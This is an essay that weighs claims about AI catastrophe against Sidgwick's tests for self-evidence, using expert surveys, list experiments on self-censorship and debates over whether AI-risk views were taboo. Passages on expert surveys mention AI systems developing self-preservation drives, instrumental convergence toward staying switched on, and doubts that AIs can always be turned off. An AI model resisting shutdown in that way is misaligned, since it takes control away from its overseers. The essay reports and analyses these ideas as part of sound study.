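### Clear terms, reflection and consistency

Sidgwick's conditions give different results for the claims that AI catastrophe is possible, that the risk is serious, that catastrophe is the likely outcome, and that a particular policy is right.

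A self-evident claim must have clear terms, and the "could" in "AI could kill everyone" is ambiguous. It may mean only that we can imagine this without contradiction. The claim is then certain but almost uninformative, like Sidgwick's sham-axioms. If "could" means that somebody might really build such a system, the claim is worth making, but it needs evidence about technology.

"Serious risk" is unclear until the speaker defines the harm and gives a rough probability, and experts use very different definitions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. "Catastrophic" meant harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause that much damage without killing anyone. Most readers wouldn't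 notice if a newspaper presented this result as a forecast about the end of the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how the risk is defined. In 2026 the institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI improves.

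The forecast of extinction also has vague terms. Yudkowsky and Soares make it depend on people using "anything like" current techniques, and two readers could disagree about whether a method invented in 2028 counts. Policies tend to be more precise, because a law has to specify how much computing power triggers it, though a precise rule can still be a bad one.

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe holds up well under careful reflection. Bengio points out that computers already beat people at many specialised tasks and that there is no scientific reason to think human intelligence is the upper limit. Williams, who is sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts, agrees that nothing in principle stops machines from matching human abilities. People who think it over rarely conclude that a catastrophe is impossible.

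Many people still think the risk is serious after reflection, but by then they are weighing evidence rather than simply seeing that the claim is true. Reflection weakens the forecast more, because a person who goes back over its steps may find that they accepted one or two only because a confident speaker went past them quickly. A policy also raises questions about enforcement and cost, which nobody can settle by reflecting.

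**Consistency.** Sidgwick says that when two seemingly self-evident claims contradict each other, at least one must be wrong or need qualifying, and we should doubt whether the corrected version will seem as evident as the original. This often happens in arguments about AI. It can seem obvious both that a very intelligent machine would stop us from switching it off and that people can always switch off a machine. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) put similar statements to 111 AI experts. It found that 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly.

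The more modest claims don't conflict in this way. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They weren't contradicting themselves, because someone can think a risk is serious and still think a forecast of it is wrong.

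With policies, the conflict is usually between values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher W. D. Ross thought it self-evident that causing harm counts against an act and that doing good counts in its favour, but he denied that the *weight* of each is self-evident. Nearly everyone will accept that killing humanity would be terrible and that curing cancer would be good, but that doesn't tell us how many years of delayed medicine a given reduction in risk is worth.

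### What the experts estimate

Most people can't examine the technical evidence on AI for themselves, so they depend on the fourth condition, agreement among competent judges. Sidgwick thought general agreement is practically the only evidence most people have for many of their most important beliefs. He added that even scientists accept most results because they believe other experts have checked them and found nothing seriously wrong.

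Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios, one in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

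| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of survivors, so the same experts should give lower figures for extinction. Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before the toll got that high, while others thought such a catastrophe more likely. When it launched the panel, the institute reported in *Introducing LEAP* that the experts differed widely over how fast AI would change society. It later corrected how it had reported one of those early questions, so it is worth checking what the experts were asked.

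*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 the average estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its users are people who enjoy forecasting and don't necessarily know much about AI.

An older survey shows the spread of opinion better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For one version of the extinction question, 1,321 of them were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Field cites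 one expert who says 99% and another who says practically zero.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question before it began, the mean answer was 50.5%. The paper's possible explanations for the difference include changes to the question, more than two years of AI progress, and the audience having chosen to come, since an event on AI catastrophe attracts people who already worry about it.

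Surveys of researchers may have a milder form of this problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey says that the team looked up demographic details of people who hadn't replied and compared them with those who had. That check is useful, but two researchers of the same age, sex and nationality can differ in how much they worry, and the more worried one may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts also found that seemingly minor changes in wording affected the answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. He recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship he had taken part in, and warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

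*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the question from the 2023 survey. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts'. This agreement doesn't meet Sidgwick's condition, because he wanted judges who have each seen the evidence for themselves, and developers train these models on much of the same text. The models' agreement therefore adds little to the evidence in that text.

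The human surveys support the modest claims much better than the bold ones. Few experts give catastrophe a probability of zero, and most of those Field surveyed thought that researchers should be concerned. But typical expert estimates are far below 50%, so most of these experts don't think catastrophe is more likely than not. On policy, Field asked when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and found little agreement even within each profession.

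### What follows from the disagreement

If it were obvious that superintelligence would kill everyone, most people who know the field should believe it by now. Most don't, which is strong evidence that the claim isn't obvious. It is much weaker evidence that the claim is false, because experts often disagree about true claims that are hard to establish, as geologists did about continental drift.

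A small calculation with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose someone starts out 80% sure that superintelligence would cause extinction, and thinks this is probably obvious to any informed person. Then he learns that experts disagree widely. The chance of such disagreement is 5% if the answer is obvious, whichever way it goes, and 80% if it is hard to see.

| What might be the case | His belief before | His belief after |
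|---|---|---|
| True, and plain to informed people | 60% | 10% |
| True, but hard to see | 20% | 51% |
| False, but hard to see | 15% | 38% |
| False, and plain to informed people | 5% | 1% |

To get the last column, he multiplies each starting belief by the chance of disagreement in that case, then divides by the sum of the four results, 0.3125. For the first row, 0.60 × 0.05 is 0.03, and 0.03 divided by 0.3125 is about 10%. His belief that the forecast is *plainly* true has fallen from 60% to 10%, but his belief that it is true has fallen only from 80% to 61%.

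The calculation doesn't account for the direction of the disagreement. Most experts in the surveys think catastrophe less likely than not, so he should probably lower his 61% further. A sceptic who thinks the danger is obvious nonsense also has to explain how so many people in the field missed what is plain to him, since half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more.

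### Explaining the dissent away

According to Sidgwick, we can stay confident when someone disagrees with us if we have more reason to suspect error in them than in ourselves. People on both sides of the AI debate say they have more reason to suspect the other side.

Some say that money distorts their opponents' judgement. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes the people who give warnings less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Bengio makes a similar complaint about arguments for faster AI development, which he says often come from very rich individuals and lobbyists with a financial interest in speed. Both complaints are reasonable, and other pressures may also affect what experts say in public. But the disagreement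 remains outside the industry. Two-thirds of the respondents in Field's survey were academics, and when he asked them whether people overstate catastrophic risks, their average answer was 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint. Industry staff averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57, though safety researchers also have careers at stake and there were only about ten of them.

Others say that the doubters don't know the arguments. Field found some support for this. He asked experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the case for doom, yet 63% of them had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew about such ideas tended to worry more. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable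 than ourselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. This is possible, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave his experts short passages to read, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their views hardly changed, and the small shifts were not statistically significant. A short passage can teach only so much, but if the conclusion were obvious to anyone who met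 the argument, we might expect Russell's warning to have changed more people's views.

The sceptics can make the same accusation in return, since the most worried experts in the survey knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning.

The last explanation is that nobody is competent to judge, because researchers don't understand the systems they build. Bengio wrote in 2024 that it was a "very simple and indisputable fact" that nobody knew how to make an AI of human ability or beyond behave morally, or even as its developers intend. He noted that the people who tell him not to worry couldn't offer a method that reliably controls even current systems. If he is right, the experts' low estimates are less reassuring, because they would be guessing too.

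But this explanation doesn't support the claim that doom is obvious. Someone who says that nobody understands these systems can't also claim to understand them well enough to be sure how they will turn out. To get from "nobody knows how to control it" to "it will kill everyone", he needs to show that nobody will learn how in time and that uncontrolled systems would nearly always be deadly. Bengio claims less than this. He asks for precautions because of the uncertainty, and objects that many people who say there is no danger feel certain of it without giving convincing reasons.

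### Doubting without dismissing

Williams describes a way to reject the boldest forecasts without calling them absurd. He discusses a "superintelligence perspective", on which AI will soon automate the work of building better AI, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world very shortly afterwards. He leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism about it. A responsible sceptic accepts how fast AI has improved and what it can already do, but expects later changes to be slower and more uneven than the enthusiasts do.

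Williams thinks none of the reasons for scepticism is conclusive. Sceptics therefore have to allow that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in societies' decisions. He says the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of growth in AI's capabilities, not its general direction. A person can agree with him about that direction and still think that people will keep very capable systems under control.

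In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. But he adds that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data could change the picture. Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no runaway acceleration. In November, Williams reports, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. Naam may still be right, since nearly doubling the rate is not a runaway loop, but his estimate now has to account for this speed-up.

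## Testing a claim that a position is off-limits

A survey shows what experts believe only if they answer honestly. People who say "nobody in the field is allowed to say this", as some do about AI, are suggesting that experts don't answer honestly or that those who disagree keep quiet. The claim is about how a group treats its members, so a reader can check it without knowing whether the position is true.

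Take an invented example. A town planner complains that in her profession "you can't say that cycle lanes hurt local shops". A reader who wants to know whether she is right can do five things:

1. Name the group and the period.
2. Name the punishment, and look for documented cases of it.
3. Compare what people say in private with what they say in public.
4. Check whether people publish the position, get money to study it and receive invitations to speak about it.
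5. Look for ordinary reasons why people might not mention it.

### The group and the punishment

People who say "You can't say that" usually don't specify which audience they mean. The planner should say whether she means her own office or her whole profession. She should also say what period she is describing, because a complaint that was accurate ten years ago may be out of date.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that must all hold before people hide a view from a researcher. They must have an audience in mind, believe it could find out or guess their answer, believe it prefers a different one, and expect bad consequences if they disappoint it. These conditions are also useful outside surveys. If the planner says her colleagues are afraid of the head of department, but everyone knows that he dislikes cycle lanes too, fear of him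 can't explain their silence.

A documented case of punishment should include what the person said, when they said it, and what somebody did to them because of it. Disagreement doesn't count. The planner was punished if her colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings over what she said, but not if they only told her that she had misread the sales figures.

A reader should also find out how many people have voiced the position without trouble. If one planner lost a promotion after criticising cycle lanes and forty others criticised them freely, the complaint looks exaggerated. But if a taboo is very strong, there may be few cases to count, because hardly anyone breaks it. Asking what happened to those who did is then more useful than counting them.

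### Measuring hidden opinion

The simplest way to learn what people privately think is to ask them anonymously, but some won't trust the promise of anonymity. Researchers therefore often use a **list experiment**. They randomly divide people into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. Each person reports only how many of the statements they agree with, not which ones.

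Suppose a researcher does this with 1,000 town planners. Half see four statements, such as "my city needs more trees" and "I usually walk to work". The other half see the same four plus "cycle lanes usually hurt nearby shops". The first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average, and the second with 2.4. The extra 0.3 comes from the added statement, so about 30% of planners agree with it. If only 12% say so when the researcher asks them directly, about 18% of planners agree with the statement but don't admit it.

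The planner who complained would then be right that some of her colleagues hide this view, but wrong if she meant that most of them share it, because 70% don't.

A planner can answer "three" without revealing what she thinks about cycle lanes, but "five" reveals her view because it means she accepts every statement. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that few people will accept all at once. The method also assumes that the added statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people report their count honestly. It can't detect views that people won't admit even to themselves.

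List experiments are imprecise because only half the people see the sensitive statement, and answers to the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that the variance of the estimate, a measure of noise, is typically about 14 times that of a direct question, so a researcher would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly. With 1,000 people, an experiment can reliably detect the hidden share only if it is larger than about 16 percentage points.

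By the same formula, the hidden share among the 1,000 planners could plausibly be from about 6 to 30 percent. With only 200 planners, the margin of error would be about 26 points either way, so the 18-point gap could well be due to chance.

### How much people hide

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment carried out by the end of 2017. They compared list results with direct answers in 264 cases where researchers had expected people to misreport. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrected several of the published figures, and the table uses the corrected ones.

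| Topic | Number of experiments | Average gap when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | 21 | People overstate it by 14 points |
| Opposition to authoritarian governments | 13 | People understate it by 8 points |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | People understate it by 8 points |
| Having voted | 10 | People overstate it by 7 points, but this could be chance |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | People understate it by 1 point, which could be chance |
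| Racial prejudice | 9 | People *overstate* it by 4 points, which could be chance |

*Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports an average understatement of only 3.5 points across the topics where researchers expected people to hide something. The understatement was largest on questions about governments that can imprison people. It was tiny for prejudice, though Blair and colleagues had expected people to conceal that.

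Anyone who claims that a large share of people in a free country secretly hold some view needs evidence about that view, because results varied too widely across the 264 experiments for the average to be a good guide to any single topic. Blair and colleagues estimate that on a new topic, people could understate a view by as much as 26 points or overstate it by as much as 19. Many of the experiments were also too small. In 98 of them, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

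In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) say they know of only two studies that checked list experiments against records of what each person had done. The direct question was more accurate in both. One study, of tax evasion by Ugandan firms, found a false positive rate of about 18% with the list method and 5% with a direct question. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the task. In the other study, on voting, people seem to have given a plausible number without properly counting.

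Direct questions can fail badly too. When asked, 85% of the Ugandan tax evaders denied evading taxes. Researchers can check answers about taxes against tax returns, but they have no similar record of private opinions to check a list experiment against. A large gap between the results of a list experiment and a direct question is some evidence that people are hiding a view, but part of the gap may come from confusion.

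Bursztyn and colleagues also describe a simpler check. Researchers ask some people how many others *would say* they agree with a policy, and ask a separate group how many *truly* agree. If the two answers are about the same, people don't think others are hiding much. This method's weakness is that people can be wrong about each other.

### When students think their peers are watching

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) tested what happens when people think others might see their answers, rather than trying to uncover hidden opinions. Between 2019 and 2023, he asked undergraduates at two University of California campuses to rate their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Some statements were on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and the use of preferred pronouns, and others were on dull ones, such as import tariffs.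 An earlier survey had shown which answers students considered socially acceptable.

He promised half the students that their answers would be anonymous. In the first wave, the others read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers and that they didn't need to give their names because the system already had them. In fact, he removed the names before sharing anything.

Across all 1,699 students, those who thought others might see their answers moved about a fifth of a point towards the acceptable side on the sensitive statements but hardly moved on the dull ones, according to the tables in Braghieri's appendix. That shift is small compared with the gap of about 1.8 points between Democrats and other students in private in the last wave. It is also much smaller than the half a point Braghieri reported in a 2021 draft, when he had results only from the first wave of about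 300 students. Readers who see a striking figure from one small study of self-censorship should expect later figures to be lower.

The experiment may still understate the effect of real social pressure. A vague hint that other students might see a survey creates much less pressure than speaking in a seminar, where everyone can see who is talking.

Even a small average shift can make public statements much less informative, because some students shade their answers and others don't. An 8 may come from a student who means 8 or from a nervous one who means 5. If every student added one point to their true answer, we could subtract it.

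Braghieri measured this loss by checking how well the answers predicted other facts about the students, such as their party. When one Democrat and one other student are picked at random, the private answers correctly identify the Democrat 82% of the time, and the public answers 75%. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, that public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones by a broader measure. Independents and Republicans changed their answers in public more than Democrats did, so the campus looked more uniform than it was.

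In a separate experiment, 656 students guessed what their peers privately thought. Orlando reports that the students tended to take public statements at face value unless the researcher drew their attention to social pressure.

### When people misjudge one another

Kuran's work on preference falsification explains how a whole group can make the same mistake. He published the idea in 1987 and later used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

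In Kuran's model, each person will speak out only after enough others have. Imagine ten people who all dislike their government. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two protesters, and the next six will join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively. The last never joins, because he wants to see ten protesters and there are only nine other people. At first there is one protester, and nobody joins him.

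Suppose one of the two people waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and is willing to join just one. That makes two protesters, so the other person who was waiting for two joins, and each new protester brings in the next until nine of the ten are on the street, though hardly anyone's opinion of the government has changed. Blair and colleagues mention that in some accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall, small protests in Leipzig had this effect by showing East Germans how many others shared their anger.

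In the model, silence is poor evidence of what people think, because a country full of hidden opponents looks much the same before the first protests as a country full of contented people. Silence therefore can't prove hidden support either. Someone who says "people secretly agree with me" needs evidence of what people say in private, such as anonymous surveys.

In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott privately asked 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes. Most of the men underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. The researchers then told half of them the true figure and offered all of them a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't heard the figure, 23% chose the service, compared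 with 32% of those who had. A few months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

These men were partly obeying a rule that most of them didn't support. A position can therefore be taboo even when few people would punish anyone for voicing it. Beliefs about what other people think can also change quickly. Braghieri describes another study, by Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin, which found that Trump's rise and his victory in 2016 made people more willing to express anti-immigration views publicly. The study suggests that the election showed people how many others already held such views.

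### Self-censorship among academics

Academics may misjudge each other in the same way. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 professors and used the interviews to choose ten conclusions that psychologists might consider taboo. They then asked other professors how confident they were that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to say so.

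For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were completely certain it was true and others completely certain it was false. Professors who were more confident in the taboo conclusions reported more self-censorship. If they really do keep quieter than their opponents, anyone who judges opinion in the field from papers and talks will overestimate how firmly the field rejects these conclusions.

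The professors most feared ostracism, attacks on social media and name-calling, according to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds*. Tenure makes a professor very hard to dismiss, but it offered no protection against these. Yet most of the professors opposed punishing colleagues for controversial research. These findings can both be true because a few hostile colleagues can frighten many people. In the mathematical model in *Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022), speakers censor themselves only if there is some chance that a listener would gain from attacking them.

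The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the team emailed 4,603 professors and got answers from 470, about one in ten. Professors who resent the taboos may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate the problem, while the most frightened may have distrusted the promise of anonymity and not replied, which would understate it. The survey also relied on professors' own accounts of how much they hold back, and people may remember holding back more easily than they remember having nothing to say.

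### Publication and ordinary silence

If people can publish a position, present it at conferences and get grants to study it, it is not off-limits in the profession as a whole, though it may still be unwelcome in some offices. The planner's complaint would look weak if the main planning journals had published several articles on cycle lanes and falling sales.

However, it matters who gets published. In 2020 Noam Chomsky, Steven Pinker and many other well-known writers signed an open letter in *Harper's Magazine* calling for more open debate. Their freedom to speak in a national magazine doesn't show that a new lecturer has the same freedom, because famous people can often say things that would make her lose her friends or her next job.

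A position may be hard to find in print for reasons unrelated to fear. A journal may have rejected the planner's article because she studied only six shops. Her colleagues may care more about housing, or the few people interested in the subject may already know her view. People also get bored with questions they consider settled, which is why an astronomer might refuse to debate whether the Earth is flat.

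While collecting list experiments, which are used to study hidden opinion, Blair and colleagues heard from many researchers who had "not found anything" and so hadn't tried to publish. These researchers didn't think it was interesting enough to write up that people were answering honestly, though nobody had forbidden them to say so.

We can separate these explanations by checking how the same people treat a similar position on the other side. If the journal also rejects articles that praise cycle lanes based on evidence from only six shops, it has high standards. If it publishes them, the planner has a reasonable complaint about bias, although bias at one journal doesn't make a position taboo.

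### Why people claim to be silenced

People who say they are being silenced may be telling the truth, but saying so also helps them persuade listeners. It gives listeners a reason why so few people agree in public, and it makes the speaker look brave. It can also protect the position from criticism if supporters treat every hostile reply as further proof of the taboo. Since listeners dislike attempts to declare a view taboo, as the ratings described earlier showed, a speaker can make opponents look bad just by accusing them of trying this.

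Some experimental evidence suggests that this works. In 1973 the psychologists Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold told students that they couldn't hear a speech because someone had censored it. The students then wanted to hear it more and moved towards the speaker's position, without having heard any of the argument. The study is old, and its students believed the speech had really been stopped, so someone who complains of censorship on a popular podcast may get less sympathy.

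More recent evidence is less direct. The Psychologist describes experiments by Michael Rosenblum and colleagues, with almost 5,000 people in total, that changed only a word or phrase, such as "illegal immigrants", in otherwise identical statements. Listeners thought speakers who used the politically incorrect version were more authentic. A speaker who announces that he is about to say something forbidden may hope for the same benefit, but the experiments didn't test such announcements. The results also call for some extra caution because Harvard found that a co-author, Francesca Gino, had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies.

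A listener can set aside the complaint that a position is off-limits and ask what reasons remain for the position. It also helps to ask the speaker what would show that the position *isn't* taboo. If the speaker won't accept publication, funding or polite disagreement as evidence, the complaint is worded so that nothing could count against it.

### Settled or silenced?

When hardly anyone voices a position, there are two common explanations. The question may be **settled**, meaning that most people who know the subject have examined the position and rejected it. Or the position's supporters may be **silenced**, meaning that many people hold it but are afraid to say so. Comparing private and public opinion can help show which explanation is the main one.

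Suppose a reader at first thinks "settled" is three times as likely as "silenced", because most unpopular positions are unpopular for ordinary reasons. Then a careful study finds a large gap between what people say in private and in public. The reader estimates that such a gap would turn up 60% of the time if people are silenced and 10% of the time if the question is settled, which makes it six times as likely if they are silenced. The odds of 3 to 1 for "settled" become 3 to 6, so "silenced" is now twice as likely as "settled".

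The result depends heavily on the quality of the study. The figures in this table are all invented.

| What the study finds | Chance of this if settled | Chance of this if silenced | Odds of settled to silenced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, careful study | 10% | 60% | 1 to 2 |
| Large gap, small and confusing study | 30% | 60% | 3 to 2 |
| No large gap, careful study | 90% | 40% | About 7 to 1 |

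A small and confusing study often finds a large gap by accident, so that result should change the reader's mind less. In the middle row, "settled" is still the more likely explanation. The last row shows that a person who cites hidden support also has to accept a good study that finds none.

Both explanations can be true, although the calculation treats them as alternatives. For example, it is settled that the Holocaust happened, and some deniers may well hide their opinion, so a survey could find a gap between private and public answers without casting doubt on the history. Both explanations can also be false, for example if nobody has looked into the question.

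Neither explanation shows whether the position is true, because experts can agree on a mistake and a view that people keep to themselves can also be wrong. If 30% of planners privately believe that cycle lanes hurt shops, that is a reason to let them speak and hear their evidence. To find out whether they are right, somebody has to compare the shops' takings before and after the lanes opened, and make the same comparison on similar streets without lanes.

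## AI positions said to be off-limits

People on several sides of the AI debate say their own view is off-limits, or used to be. Some of these claims are years old, so we can look at what happened to the people who spoke up anyway.

### Fear of extinction among AI researchers

On 30 March 2023, the day after Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME, the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked her whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. A few weeks later, David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, began an essay in *New Scientist* with this scene and asked why so many of his colleagues dismissed the danger.

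Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction*, attributes AI researchers' dismissal of extinction warnings to the field's culture and history. AI had been through several rounds of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They aimed at narrower goals, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders began to warn of extinction, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. Krueger thinks the researchers themselves often didn't know the arguments, which fits Field's later finding that most experts had barely heard of instrumental convergence.

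The punishment for raising AI risk was ridicule. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in the field, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A doctoral student who heard that might well have kept quiet. But Krueger doesn't name anyone who lost a job or a grant over this, and some people who raised the risk did well. Stuart Russell published a book about it in 2019 and remained a leading professor at Berkeley. Krueger co-wrote a long report in 2020 on research to prevent human extinction from AI, and Cambridge hired him the following year.

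There is some evidence that AI researchers' private opinions differ from their public ones. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, had run a smaller one in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that the median researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. That would have surprised anyone who had followed the field only through its talks and papers. But a researcher who answers "5%" when asked and never otherwise mentions the risk isn't necessarily hiding anything. He may think the danger is decades away, or that there is nothing useful to say about it yet.

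The silence ended quickly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, left Google in May 2023, mainly so he could criticise the company freely. By the end of that month, he and Bengio had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, along with the heads of the leading AI companies.

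Hinton and Bengio said that they had changed their minds because AI was improving much faster than they had expected. If fear had kept them quiet, we might expect them to say that they had been worried for years. Hinton's resignation shows that an employee may hold back out of tact towards his employer, but that restraint is much narrower than a taboo across the field. The threat of ridicule probably silenced some junior researchers, but a change of belief better explains the earlier silence of the famous ones.

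### Slowing AI down

In her December 2022 essay, Grace complains that even people who already feared AI would kill everyone wouldn't consider trying to slow it down. In her caricature, they decide to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When someone suggests stopping people from building dangerous AI, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people and that they aren't delusional.

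She writes that the usual answer was "of course not", after which people avoided the subject, and she agrees with another writer that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo". She cautions that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might have been different in Washington. People did discuss related ideas under other names, such as favouring safer kinds of AI research over riskier ones, or slowing down at some later stage, but she found little interest in working to slow AI directly and immediately.

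Most of the reasons people gave her had nothing to do with fear of punishment. Some thought China or a reckless company would overtake anyone who slowed down. Others thought worldwide coordination was hopeless, or that regulators wouldn't understand the technology. A few argued that faster progress now would make later progress smoother and therefore safer. She also suspected that some people hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and that some couldn't bear to sound like Luddites, though they were less keen to defend these motives.

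One reason was that many people in AI safety had friends at the AI companies and wanted to keep their goodwill. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who feared that a campaign for regulation would make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Some people called such campaigning "defecting" against the researchers. Grace objects that the word makes campaigning sound immoral, and that "we might get punished" would be more honest.

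This describes an expected punishment, but it would have fallen on the whole movement, whether or not a particular member had spoken. It was also a tactical judgement that people could state openly. Byrnes, for instance, thought regulation would fail anyway.

Nobody seems to have punished Grace. She says that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them in person, and she thanks 28 people for discussion or encouragement. Earlier in 2022, on an online forum for people worried about AI, somebody had called a similar idea taboo. Another member replied that he had been discussing it with people for five years, and the first person withdrew the word. A third still felt inhibited when she thought about the idea, though she found the feeling hard to describe. Her experience shouldn't be ignored, because people can feel a social rule that nobody has stated.

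*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* makes a similar complaint about AI safety and about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its author had heard "surprisingly little open discussion" of slowing AI, and thought that people who spoke up were implicitly branded "fringe" or "radical". Such a label can damage a career. But the claim is hard to check, because the branding was implicit and the passage doesn't say who did it or what it led to.

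The taboo, whatever its exact form, didn't last. The open letter asking for a six-month pause came out three months after Grace's essay and collected tens of thousands of signatures. After March 2023, anyone who still called the idea unsayable needed to specify a fairly small group where that was true. The taboo may still have been real before then, because unpopular rules can collapse quickly, as in Kuran's model.

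### The change by late 2026

By the end of 2026, the people running the leading AI companies were asking for some limit on the speed or power of AI. They did not all want the same limit, and none of them wanted to stop.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they asked for | What they left out or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies | American support for tools that would make it possible to pace AI development | A slowdown now |
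| September | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Slower improvement in AI's abilities, with outside evaluators inside each company | A halt to training |
| November | Amodei | Laws that include "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI | Stopping or pausing development |
| November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Where the first limit should be |

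The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is good evidence against a taboo inside the companies. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added under his own name that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. An employee runs little risk by signing something that his chief executive has signed. But this is evidence only about the letter's mild request, and companies might be less accepting of an employee who wanted the government to close them down.

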